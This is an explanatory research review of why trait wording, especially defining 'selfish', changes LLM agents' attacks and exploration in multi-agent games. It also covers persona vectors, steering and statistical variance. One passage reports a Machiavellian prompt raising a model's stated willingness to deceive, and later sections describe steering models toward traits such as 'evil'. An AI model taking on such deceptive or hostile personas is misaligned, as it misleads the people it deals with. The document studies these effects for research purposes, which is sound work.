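*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) finds that models play immoral characters less faithfully than moral ones, and that alignment training substantially widens this gap by making the words needed for an immoral character less likely. Boosting the suppressed traits as the model wrote narrowed the gap without retraining. This is reasonably good evidence that training contributes to the gap, but since training widened it, training presumably didn't create all of it.

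A small experiment in *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) fits the idea that crude and subtle vices can change separately. One test used a prompt to give Llama 3.3 70B a Machiavellian persona. On twelve short scenarios about exploitation, aggression, deception and similar conduct, the model's average score rose from 1.4 to 4.8 out of 5. An average that high is possible only if its stated willingness to deceive also rose sharply. Yet in a separate game where it could mislead a trusting partner for gain, its answers were the same with and without the persona. With five trials per condition and only six rounds of the game, this is no more than suggestive evidence that a prompt can change what a model says about a vice more readily than how it acts.

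There is also some evidence that selfish wording doesn't disturb aligned models more than unaligned ones. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models, before and after alignment training, on how well they predicted people's real decisions in bargaining and other repeated games. The unaligned versions predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In two of the games, the study also varied the prompt, and the unaligned versions won 101 to 5 with the standard prompt and 100 to 6 with a selfish persona. If selfish wording disturbed the aligned models in particular, their disadvantage should have grown with the selfish persona, but it didn't. However, predicting what people will do isn't the same task as acting selfishly, so an aligned model could predict equally well under both prompts and still behave oddly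 when it has to act selfishly itself.

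## Why might a definition replace attacks with exploration?

Nobody has tested why the orchard agents with a definition of selfishness attacked less and explored more. Mosquera and colleagues don't suggest a cause, and their article leaves out the definition, so any explanation involves some guesswork about what it contained. Four explanations seem plausible:

- The definition replaces a hostile stereotype of selfish people with something milder.
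- It gives the agent something to look for, namely apples, and exploring is how to find them.
- It tips the balance between other parts of the prompt, some of which encourage attacking and some exploring.
- It makes the agents spread out, so they meet less often and have fewer chances to attack.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. They all depend on how the personality text reaches the agent's decisions, which the article's appendices show in some detail.

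### How one phrase enters five prompts

The appendices contain five prompts: one each for reacting, planning and acting, and two for reflecting. All five have a slot for the personality text and instruct the model to answer as if it were the agent. In all but the reacting prompt, the slot comes directly after the agent's name, before any information about apples or trees.

Suppose the definition contained the phrase "gathers every apple it can find". The phrase is invented, but this is the route it would take:

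1. Reacting. GPT-3.5 reads the phrase along with the current observations and decides whether the agent's plan still fits. If there are no apples in view, it may well decide that it doesn't.
2. Planning. GPT-3.5 reads the phrase again and writes new goals and a long-term plan. The prompt rules out specific actions in the plan, so the result might be "locate the trees with the most apples".
3. Reflecting. About every three rounds, GPT-3.5 reads the phrase twice more, once when it writes questions about recent events and once when it draws insights from the agent's memories. An agent that gathers apples would probably ask where they grow.
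4. Acting. GPT-4 reads the phrase together with the goals, the plan and the ten latest insights, all of which GPT-3.5 wrote after reading the same phrase.

The models read the personality text two to five times per turn, depending on whether the agent replans and reflects. If the agent chooses a new action every round, the model reads the text roughly 270 to 370 times in a 100-round game. The phrase also influences later rounds through the agent's own notes. An agent gains about one insight per round, so each insight stays in the acting prompt for around ten rounds.

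Repetition alone can't explain why the two groups differed, because "You are selfish" is repeated in the same way. But repetition could turn a small difference in meaning into a large difference in behaviour. The models also have to interpret the bare label each time they read it. GPT-3.5 might interpret selfishness as hoarding when it plans and as rivalry when it reflects, while a definition would keep the meaning more consistent.

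The models' written reasoning at each stage would help to check this. Mosquera and colleagues say that the data from every simulation are available, so someone could look for where the two groups start to diverge.

### A milder idea of selfishness

If a prompt describes an agent only as "selfish", the model has to infer the rest of the character. Selfish people in stories are often unpleasant in other ways too, so the model may produce a hostile character that chooses "immobilize player" from the permitted actions when a rival appears. Defining selfishness as taking apples gives the model a character without the hostility, and the agent spends those turns on something else.

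This explanation is plausible because harsh adjectives made some models much more disagreeable than a neutral paraphrase did. But it does not easily account for the agents given no personality, which attacked about as often as those told to be selfish without a definition. If the word "selfish" made agents hostile, agents that never read it should have attacked less. And if the definition only removed that hostility, attacks should have fallen to the default level, not below it.

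The explanation avoids this problem if the model treats a definition as a complete account of how the character behaves, so that anything left out seems out of character. For example, under the greedy persona that Kulshreshtha and colleagues wrote for their fishery game, the agent should take as much as possible, explain why it deserves more, and refuse to compromise, but nothing in the persona is about attacking anyone. Their game has no attack action, but an orchard agent with a similar definition would have guidance on taking apples and none on firing the beam. That could suppress even the attacks that agents make by default.

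This version also fits the cooperative agents, which rarely attacked with or without a definition. But it assumes that their definition didn't recommend attacking greedy neighbours, and the article doesn't make clear whether it did.

Neither version explains why the agents explored. An agent that gives up attacking could also walk to an apple or stay where it is. If the agents spent nearly all the turns freed from attacking on exploration, the definition or some other part of the prompt must have made exploring attractive.

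Researchers could test the stereotype explanation by replacing "selfish" with "you put your own interests first". If agents given the milder phrase attacked just as often, a hostile stereotype would be an unlikely cause. They could test the modified version by adding to the definition that a selfish agent sometimes attacks others. If attacks stayed rare, their omission from the original definition wouldn't explain why they were rare.

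### Something to look for

A definition may also give the agent a practical aim. If selfishness means gathering apples, the agent needs to know where the apples are. It can see only part of the map, so it spends turns exploring, which leaves fewer for attacks.

How much extra exploration would reduce attacks depends on which actions it replaces. As an invented example, suppose an agent spends 20 of 100 turns exploring and 15 attacking. If exploring doubles to 40 turns and replaces the other actions in proportion, those actions shrink from 80 turns to 60, and attacks fall by only a quarter, from 15 to about 11. For a larger drop, exploring would have to replace attacks more than other actions, perhaps because an agent with a clear aim has no use for them.

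The bots in the harder orchard games, which had learned to pursue apples without restraint, explored less than the LLM agents did. Mosquera and colleagues attribute the bots' higher rewards mainly to their habit of taking every apple in view before doing anything else. An agent that only wants apples has little reason to explore while it can see some, so the extra exploration by agents given the definition should occur mostly on turns with no apples in view. If those agents explored just as much with apples in view, that would be evidence against this explanation.

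A definition about gathering apples could also have led to more attacks, because a rival at the same tree takes apples that the agent could have had, and a hit removes that rival for five steps. Even if the definition made agents more eager to gather apples, it didn't make them approach last apples more often, and the article doesn't mention higher rewards.

GovSim, the simulation of a shared resource introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), provides some support for the general idea that concrete instructions affect agents more than abstract ones. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons in total, or 10 each, and it will be full again the next month.

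Most models overfished. The researchers suspected that the models didn't work out what would happen if everyone was greedy, so they added a sentence to each agent's memory. It gave a specific amount and said that the fish would decrease next month if everyone took more than that. This sentence combines a moral idea, considering what would happen if everybody did the same, with a number that an agent can act on directly.

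*Reproducibility Study*, the repeat with small open models, confirmed that the sentence helped but found that the improvement came mainly from the number. Abstract ethical prompts consistently did worse than prompts with explicit numerical guidance. A behavioural definition of selfishness might have a similar advantage over the bare label, because the model can act on it without much interpretation. The parallel is loose, though, because the GovSim sentence describes how the lake works rather than the agent's character, and the simulation has no attacks to reduce.

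### Threats, opportunities and unexplored land

The personality text is only a small part of what the models read, and several other passages affect whether an agent attacks or explores.

| Passage in the prompts | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The plan should "maximize its wellbeing" in the long term | Makes every agent somewhat self-interested |
| The model has to name the biggest threats to the agent | Draws attention to other agents |
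| The model has to name opportunities with the greatest long-term benefit | Draws attention to apples and trees |
| The share of the map that the agent has explored | Shows that there is more to discover |
| A reminder that moving towards the edge of the view brings new observations | Gives a ready reason to explore |

The question about threats may be an important cause of attacks. None of the objects in the world description can hurt an agent, so a model that has to name a threat will probably name another agent. The model then has to list actions that address the threat, and the obvious one is to immobilise that agent.

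The instruction to pursue long-term wellbeing would also explain why adding "You are selfish" changed so little. The agents already had a self-interested aim, which the label mostly repeated. Without anything more specific to act on, they kept reacting to threats. A definition about apples would have drawn their attention to opportunities instead, and the passages about the map would have led them to explore.

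This explanation accounts for the agents without a personality better than the stereotype explanation does, because it attributes attacks to the part of the prompt that all agents share. It also fits the cooperative agents, which had to name threats too but rarely attacked. A personality text can therefore evidently outweigh the rest of the prompt.

But the passages were the same in all five conditions, so they can explain the difference only in combination with the definition. It also isn't obvious why a definition about apples would make agents pay less attention to threats, since an agent that wants every apple might see its neighbours as a greater threat.

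Other experiments show that the text around a decision can strongly affect what agents do. In Masumori and Ikegami's starvation test, one sentence about a game greatly reduced GPT-4o's attacks, although that result rests on very few trials. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) changed GovSim's story from sharing fish to housemates removing trash. The mathematics stayed the same, but most of the models that had failed with the fish kept the house liveable for all twelve months. GPT-4o mini, for example, went from lasting one month to lasting twelve. The researchers noticed that agents sometimes discussed taking turns with the trash, which they never did with the fish, perhaps because people often share household chores this way.

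Researchers could test this explanation by removing the question about threats and the two passages about the map from the acting prompt. If the definition still reduced attacks as much as before, the balance between these passages couldn't be the reason.

### Fewer meetings

The acting prompt requires an attack to include a valid name and a position from the current observations, so an agent can usually attack only when another agent is in view. The number of attacks therefore depends on how often agents meet as well as on how willing they are to attack.

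Suppose that an agent attacks on 30% of the turns when it can see another agent. These numbers are invented too:

- If it can see another agent on 50 turns, it makes 0.3 × 50 = 15 attacks.
- If it can see another agent on 20 turns, it makes 0.3 × 20 = 6 attacks.

The second agent is just as likely to attack when it has company, although it looks much more peaceful. An agent that has company on 50 turns and attacks on 12% of them would also make 6 attacks, so the total doesn't show whether the agent has become less aggressive or more solitary. Smaller changes in both could also produce the same total. If turns with company fell from 50 to 30 and the attack rate on those turns fell from 30% to 20%, the agent would again make 6 attacks.

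In the orchard, a definition that encouraged exploring could have sent the three agents to different trees. But exploring could also bring agents together, since one that wanders between six trees may meet more neighbours than one that stays at its own. The explanation is therefore incomplete without something in the definition that makes the agents spread out.

*How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) provides some evidence that personality text changes how agents move. In the study, 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash move on a flat surface, and each plays the prisoner's dilemma with every agent within a certain distance. At each step, the model decides whether to cooperate, and how far and in which direction to move. Each agent's prompt includes a score from 0 to 1 for each of the big five personality dimensions, with a note that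 0.5 is average for a person.

More extraverted agents moved further, with a correlation of 0.58. More agreeable agents moved less (−0.22) and had more neighbours (0.21). More neurotic agents cooperated less (−0.23) and tended to withdraw from others. In an earlier experiment with people, neurotic participants instead switched often between cooperating and defecting.

Giving agents personality scores also reduced how many others they met. When agents remembered one past interaction with each opponent, those with scores had 3.75 neighbours on average, compared with 7.12 for agents without scores. These agents could not attack, but if they had attacked at a fixed rate per neighbour, the scores would have roughly halved the number of attacks without making any agent more peaceful. The agents with scores were also much less cooperative, at 26% compared with 83%.

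The simulation's prompt presents positions as social relationships, so moving away from someone is already a social act, whereas orchard agents explore to find apples. Hishiki and colleagues also noticed that defecting agents drifted to the left and cooperating ones to the upper right. They suggest that the model may tend to pick an up-right direction in positive situations and 180 degrees, the midpoint of the range, when nothing nearby provides a clear motive. Orchard agents choose coordinates when they explore, so similar tendencies could affect where they go.

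The study also suggests that an early conflict can have lasting effects. For agents with personality scores, cooperation fell from 90% with no memory to 26% with one remembered interaction per opponent and 8% with three. As memory got longer, agents referred more often to past defections in the reasons they gave. Orchard agents also remember what happens to them, and an agent that gets hit is told who attacked it. If the definition prevented a few attacks early in the game, it may also have prevented retaliation.

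Agents' willingness to attack may depend on where they are. A 2025 paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* describes a closed version of Commons Harvest, in which apples grow in rooms that agents have reason to defend, and another version in which protecting a room takes two agents. An agent guarding a patch has more reason to attack a visitor than an agent that meets one in the open, so the 30% in the example might not stay constant when agents spread out.

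The games with a single tree, where agents could hardly avoid each other, did not include a definition. Adding one would be a good test of this explanation. If the definition reduced attacks there too, fewer meetings between agents couldn't be the main cause. At the average cost in the appendix, ten games with the definition and ten without would cost about $17.

Researchers could also use the existing logs to divide each agent's attacks by the number of turns on which it had another agent in view. A clearly lower rate for agents with the definition would mean they were less willing to attack, while a similar rate would mean they just had fewer opportunities. Pedro's games offer a useful comparison because he had the definition and shared a map with two agents that had no personality. The article reports whom those two attacked but not how often Pedro attacked them. His rate wouldn't settle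 the matter, though, because the other two had been warned about him and he may have been retaliating.

### Would the effect shrink with newer models?

The explanations make different predictions about newer models.

| Explanation | Prediction for newer models |
|---|---|
| A milder idea of selfishness | The effect shrinks if newer models work out what self-interest requires in the game instead of imitating a hostile character. |
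| Something to look for | The effect shrinks, because newer models should realise without a definition that points come from apples and that exploring helps to find them. |
| Balance within the prompt | No clear prediction. Models that follow instructions more closely might give more weight to the definition, but also to the question about threats. |
| Fewer meetings | The effect shrinks only if the definition no longer changes where agents go. |

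The two explanations that predict a smaller effect in newer models predict different behavior from agents given only the label. If newer models no longer need a definition to identify what to look for, these agents should explore about as much as those given the definition. If newer models associate selfishness with milder behavior, these agents should attack less but wouldn't necessarily explore more.

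GovSim gives some reason to expect a smaller effect. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* (van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues, 2025) found that explicit limits significantly helped older models, while newer ones coped better when the limits were only implicit. Curvo and colleagues show how large the benefit can be. The table gives the average number of months, out of twelve, that the fish lasted with and without the added sentence.

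| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

Among these models, ability seems to matter more than age. GPT-4o mini is newer than GPT-4 Turbo but needed the sentence, while Llama 2 13B was apparently too weak to use it. The orchard agents ran partly on GPT-3.5, which gained eleven months from the sentence, and partly on GPT-4, whose Turbo version gained none. If the definition worked mainly by stating an inference the model didn't make by itself, it probably had most of its effect in the planning and reflecting stages, which GPT-3.5 handled. Researchers could check this by swapping the model in one stage at a time.

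The table also shows that a measure can hide an effect. The fish already lasted all twelve months with GPT-4o, so the sentence couldn't improve that figure. But the agents' total gain rose from 71 to 116, out of a possible 120, because they had been taking less than they safely could. Similarly, if newer models rarely attacked in the orchard, whatever their personality, the difference in attacks would disappear, but the definition might still change how much they explored.

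Newer models may also be more selfish by default. *CoopEval*, a benchmark that compares ways of getting LLM agents to cooperate, warns that smarter models tend to behave more selfishly. If so, adding the label "selfish" might change even less than it did with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A repeat of the experiment would therefore need the group with no assigned personality as well as the two selfish groups.

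The experiment could conveniently be repeated in the version of the orchard that Guo and colleagues built for 2026 models. Their agents send the model a single request per step, in which it chooses an action and can edit its notes, so a definition would appear in one prompt per step instead of up to five. If the definition had as much effect there as in the older design, with the same models in both, its repetition across the stages would not have been important.

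## What does a trait description change inside the model?

The explanations given so far for the orchard result concern the text the models read and the world they act in. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also measure what a word such as "selfish" changes inside it, then make a similar change without the word.

### Lists of numbers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers updates this list, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. The model in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for example, has 48 layers, each of which produces 5,120 numbers per token. A single number is rarely meaningful to a person, but a pattern of changes across the whole list can correspond to a trait. Researchers call such a pattern a direction.

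A simple way to find a trait's direction is to average the activations with and without the trait, and subtract:

v = mean(h with trait) − mean(h without trait)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer. As an invented example, suppose h has only two numbers, the first rising with self-interest and the second with hostility.

- Two prompts without the trait give (1, 1) and (3, 1), so their mean is (2, 1).
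- Two prompts with "You are selfish" give (5, 3) and (7, 5), so their mean is (6, 4).
- The direction is v = (6, 4) − (2, 1) = (4, 3).

Adding half of v to a neutral state of (2, 1) gives (4, 2.5), and subtracting half gives (0, −0.5). This is called steering. Here it changes self-interest and hostility together, because v reflects every difference between the two sets of prompts.

Suppose that a definition mentions only self-interest, and the prompts containing it have a mean of (6, 1). The direction is then (4, 0), and adding it leaves hostility unchanged. Researchers could reasonably call either direction "selfishness". They often compare directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two directions, it is 0.8.

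### What "selfish" changes in the dictator game

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks for such differences in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, as it plays the dictator game. The prompts describe the model as "a generous decision maker" or "a selfish decision maker" and are otherwise identical. A neutral prompt leaves out the adjective.

The researchers took the ten most likely next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged them, weighted by probability. On this measure, the model gave away 46.4% of the money with the neutral prompt, 49.1% with the generous persona and 22.1% with the selfish one. The generous persona raised giving by only 2.7 percentage points, so about 90% of the gap between the two personas comes from the selfish one.

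To find what differed inside the model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and people can often guess what it represents from the words it makes more likely. The search had five steps:

1. Subtract the activations for the selfish prompt from those for the generous one, at the last token of the prompt and in each of the 32 layers.
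2. Score each feature by how far this difference points in the feature's direction.
3. Repeat this with eight more pairs of prompts, which vary the sum of money, the adjectives or the wording of the task.
4. For each pair, shortlist up to 1,000 active features per layer with the largest scores, positive or negative. Keep only features that make all nine shortlists with the same sign.
5. Rank the remaining features by the average size of their scores and take the top 2,048, or 0.024% of all features.

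The selected features were concentrated in the middle layers. The researchers then checked which other tasks activated them. They classified 327 features as being for quick judgments, such as whether a film review is positive, and 328 as being for reasoning in several steps, such as solving math word problems.

To test whether the features affected the model's choices, the researchers ran the generous prompt but set selected features to the values they had under the selfish prompt.

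| Features replaced | Fall in average giving |
|---|---|
| Reasoning features | 10.3 percentage points |
| Quick-judgment features | 1.0 percentage point |
| Equally large random set of unclassified features | 0.6 percentage points |

The two prompts differed by 27 points, so the reasoning features alone reproduced more than a third of the gap. The reverse replacement made the selfish model more generous. Replacing both classified groups had nearly the same effect as replacing all 2,048 features.

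Some of the selected features promoted emotional words, and the researchers classified about 90% of these as negative because they promoted words such as "hate" and "sad". Changing the emotional features hardly affected giving, but changing features that promoted words such as "zero" or "split" affected it substantially. Negative emotion seems to be part of the contrast between "generous" and "selfish" without determining how much money the model gives. It might have more effect in the orchard, where agents can attack, than in the dictator game, where they can't.

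### Less generosity or smaller numbers?

The researchers also combined the differences in the classified features into a steering vector and applied it with the neutral prompt. Adding the vector moved the model towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the model towards giving nothing. It also worked in other games. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its money without the vector, 43.2% when the researchers added it and 2.8% when they subtracted it.

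This is good evidence that the features influence choices in these games, but the features may represent possible answers rather than a motive. Some promote "0" or "50", which are answers to the question. The more selfish answer is also the smaller number in every game tested, including the ultimatum game, where a selfish responder should set a low minimum for the offers it will accept.

As a check, the researchers applied the vector to three short mathematical puzzles. The answers hardly changed, so the vector evidently doesn't shift every number the model produces. But a puzzle has one correct answer, so a mild preference for small numbers may affect it less than it affects a free choice. All nine pairs of prompts asked for the amount the other player gets. Asking how much the model keeps would be a better test, because the selfish answer would then be the larger number.

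### Do "selfish" and "egoistic" use the same features?

Each of the nine pairs contrasts "generous" or "prosocial" with "selfish" or "egoistic", and all four combinations appear. "Selfish" is in five pairs and "egoistic" in four. With either word, the model gave less than with "generous" or "prosocial".

The study doesn't show whether the two words act through mostly the same features or share only a few. The features that passed the screening responded consistently to both words, so there is some overlap. But the screening also removed any feature that responded to only one word, and the study doesn't report how many of these there were.

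The replacements and the steering vector also used only the generous and selfish prompts, so they can't show whether reversing the same features would cancel the effect of "egoistic". Researchers could subtract the activations for "egoistic" from those for "selfish", then test whether the features that differ affect giving. They could also compare "selfish" with and without a definition in the same way.

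### From a written description to a persona vector

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes a method from Chen and colleagues' 2025 work on persona vectors. It derives a trait's direction automatically from a description in ordinary language. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, use it for altruism in the open model Qwen 2.5-7B:

1. They describe altruistic answers as ones that emphasise benefiting others, often at a cost and without expecting anything back.
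2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 50 moral dilemmas, for example about charity or helping coworkers.
3. They combine each dilemma with five instructions that encourage altruism and five that encourage self-interest, which gives 500 prompts.
4. GPT-4.1 mini rates every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. They keep a pair only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.
5. They run the answers through Qwen, average the activations over each answer, and subtract the self-interested mean from the altruistic one.
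6. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the resulting vector at layer 20 while it writes.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies a similar procedure to 240 traits, so making a vector for selfishness should be straightforward.

The description affects the vector through the instructions, the answers and the judge's ratings, although it doesn't appear in the formula. If researchers changed a description of selfishness from "puts its own interests first" to "hurts others to get ahead", the model would write different answers and the judge would keep different ones, which would change the averages and probably the vector. Sun and Zhang's instructions for self-interest recommend protecting one's time and money, and helping when there is something to gain. None recommends harming anyone, so the contrast is unlikely to add aggression to the vector.

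Sun and Zhang raised the amount Qwen gave in the dictator game from $15 out of $100 to as much as $55 by adding three times the altruism vector. Subtracting the vector made the model only slightly more selfish, and subtracting more than twice the vector increased its offers in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the exact reverse of altruism inside the model. However, *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors for opposing personality traits pointed in nearly opposite directions, so this may depend on the trait. A study of selfishness should probably start from a description of selfishness instead of reversing an altruism vector.

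Steering can also change what a model writes more than what it does. In a game about making amends for a past loss, adding the vector multiplied by five tripled ratings of the model's altruism but raised the amount it paid by only 50%.

### Would a different wording give a different direction?

None of these studies compares a vector made from a trait label with one made from a definition. The closest evidence on wording comes from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which extracted vectors for "evil" from character descriptions, dialogue or narration. All three vectors made the model more evil. The effect of the vector from descriptions varied with the kind of text used in the test. It raised evil ratings by 11.2 points in descriptions, 21.5 in dialogue and 6.7 in narration.

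A direction can also depend on the prompts researchers use to find it. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found a direction that controlled whether Llama-3-8B cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. By setting the model's activation along it to different values, they could move the probability of cooperation from 0% to 92.5%.

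They then repeated the extraction with three new sets of prompts. The new directions were almost identical to each other, with cosine similarities of at least 0.978, but nearly at right angles to the original. Setting the activation along the new direction raised the probability of cooperation to at most 51%, so a direction that researchers can find repeatedly isn't necessarily one the model relies on for its decision.

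Renaming the moves also changed how often models cooperated, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Three larger models cooperated in 89% to 100% of rounds when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", and in 36% to 52% when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos renamed them "Circle" and "Square". In Llama-3-8B, a late surge towards cooperation inside the network disappeared with the new names. The word "selfish" could therefore plausibly trigger an internal response that a definition without the word would not.

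Persona vectors could help test whether a definition of selfishness replaces a hostile stereotype, because they can measure a trait as well as change it. *Neural Transparency* (2025) checked how well vector scores matched the level of a trait stated in a prompt. The stated level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination. If vectors for selfishness and hostility passed such a check, researchers could use them to score a prompt with the label alone and one with a definition. The idea would gain support if the definition lowered the hostility score but not the selfishness score.

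### From single answers to many turns

Most of this evidence comes from single answers, while the orchard agents made many decisions in a changing world. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) steered the big five personality traits of models playing ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Steering Mistral-Nemo towards agreeableness raised its median rate of cooperation with a partner who always defected from 0 to 0.44. Against a random partner, its rate of retaliation fell from 1.00 to 0.25. When both players were steered towards agreeableness, their combined prison time fell by 60%.

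Steering can therefore affect play over several rounds between two agents. But Ong and colleagues didn't test selfishness or compare a label with a definition, and their agents could only cooperate, defect and exchange one-word messages. The study can't show that a direction explains why agents attack or explore.

A fixed trait may also explain only part of an agent's behaviour over time. In one game in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a model with no assigned character cooperated for seven rounds with a partner who always cooperated, then defected for the remaining 23. Across 250 games, changes in the model's belief about its partner tended to come before changes in its intended move. An orchard agent might attack because it starts to see a neighbour as a threat, even if its selfishness stays constant.

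A definition of selfishness could affect how altruistic the agent expects others to be, as well as its own motives. Sun and Zhang found partly separate directions inside the model for its own altruism and for the altruism it expected from others, so researchers would need to measure both.

Researchers couldn't record the activations of the original orchard agents, because OpenAI hasn't released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They would have to repeat the experiment with an open model and record its activations on every turn. If agents given the definition had lower hostility scores even when a rival was in view, fewer encounters couldn't fully explain why they attacked less.

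## Could the difference between two wordings be chance?

If someone ran the same orchard game twice with the same prompts, the number of attacks would almost certainly differ. A gap between agents with only a label and agents that also have a definition is therefore evidence about the definition only if it is larger than the gaps that arise anyway. Those have three sources:

- Sampling: the model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.
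- The course of the game: a small early event, such as who reaches a tree first, can change everything that follows.
- The choice of wording: researchers use one definition out of many that mean the same, and another might have led to more or fewer attacks.

### The same prompt, a different answer

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the model should always take the most likely token, but answers can still vary because of how graphics chips process many requests in parallel.

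Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, measured how much sampling affects the answers models give. They asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, using ten versions of the prompt, and collected 100 answers for each combination of model and prompt. Some versions only changed the phrasing or added spelling errors, while others gave the model an example or a creative persona. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance, a measure of how widely the answers differ.

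| Source | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeating the same prompt with the same model | 11% | 34% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |

The prompt mattered more than three times as much as sampling for originality, but sampling mattered eight times as much as the prompt for the number of ideas in the same answers. So in the orchard, wording could have a clear effect on attacks while differences in exploration were mostly due to chance, or the other way round.

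### The same rules, a different history

Runs of the same simulation differ even without a language model. *SocioVerse2* (2026) includes ten social simulations, each run ten times, in which agents follow simple rules. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the ten-run average, single runs scored 0.911. When language models made the agents' decisions instead, runs scored between 0.885 and 0.900 against the same average, so the models added little variation.

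Language-model agents can also magnify a small early difference. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), twelve agents play a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In every round, half the agents are donors, who can give units to a partner, and the partner receives twice the amount given. After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survive, and six new ones write their strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. This continues for ten generations.

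Vallinder and Hughes ran the game five times for each model with the same prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents built up cooperation in three runs but not in the other two. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50%, 53% and 54% of their units in the three cooperative runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may need a minimum level of early generosity to develop cooperation.

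Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. If early generosity had no influence, the three successful runs would be the three most generous 10% of the time by chance. But the runs ended very differently even though the prompt was the same. If Claude's groups succeed 60% of the time, two runs with identical prompts would have opposite outcomes 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If a researcher had changed a word between those two runs, they could easily have attributed the difference to that word.

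Variation between runs also depends on the model. All five GPT-4o runs became less cooperative over the generations, so a few runs would have been enough to see that trend.

### Ten games or thirty agents?

Ten orchard games with three agents each produce thirty attack counts, but counts from the same game aren't independent. An agent that gets hit may retaliate, which raises both agents' counts, and an agent that strips a tree leaves less for the other two. Treating related observations as independent is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in one run, which is one experimental unit observed a million times.

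The effect on precision depends on how similar agents in the same game are. With m agents per game and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of an average is larger than it would be for independent agents by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With three agents per game and an invented correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so thirty agents give as much information as fifteen independent ones. If agents in a game always behaved identically, the factor would be 3, and thirty agents would give as much information as ten. Researchers rarely know ρ in advance, but they can avoid needing it by reducing each game to one number, such as its total attacks, and comparing the ten totals for one description with the ten for the other. The sample size is then ten games per description, whatever ρ is.

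Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) estimated such correlations in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. Eight copies of a model discussed a budget in pairs for 30 rounds and took a short personality test before and after. The correlation between agents in the same run ranged from −0.079 to 0.129 across four sets of runs. At the top of this range the factor is 1.91, so eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones. The correlation could also be negative in the orchard, because an apple taken by one agent is unavailable to the others. Treating agents as independent would then make the evidence look weaker than it is.

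Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting group is a single data point, mainly because the discussions changed the agents' test answers. This doesn't by itself show that the agents became dependent on each other, because they could all have changed independently. Copies that wrote alone for as long changed about three-quarters as much. The design of the orchard games is a stronger reason to count each game as one data point. The researchers assigned each description to a whole game, so they made ten assignments per description, not thirty.

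A test with too few runs can't give strong evidence against chance, however large the difference. In one extra test, Zheng and colleagues had three runs in each of two groups, and they compared the observed difference with the differences from all possible ways of dividing the six runs into two groups of three. There are only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result has a *p*-value of 0.10 (2/20). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. With five runs in each group, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.008.

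### Other words for the same thing

More runs with the same wording reduce the influence of sampling and of the course of each game, but they don't measure the effect of changing the wording, which can be large. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of self-directed agents, tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B in an education scenario. With the original prompt, the model wrote in 60% of runs that it needed an instruction. It did so in no runs with one rewording and in every run with another. If the true rate were 60% with every wording, about one in 10,000 sets of ten runs would contain no such statement.

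*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports a similar case with GPT-5.2 in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Over 30 pairs of runs, two ways of writing the same strategic persona led to cooperation rates 75.2 percentage points apart. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance. But if a change of format alone can shift cooperation that much, a gap between one label and one definition could come from features of the text other than whether it defines the trait.

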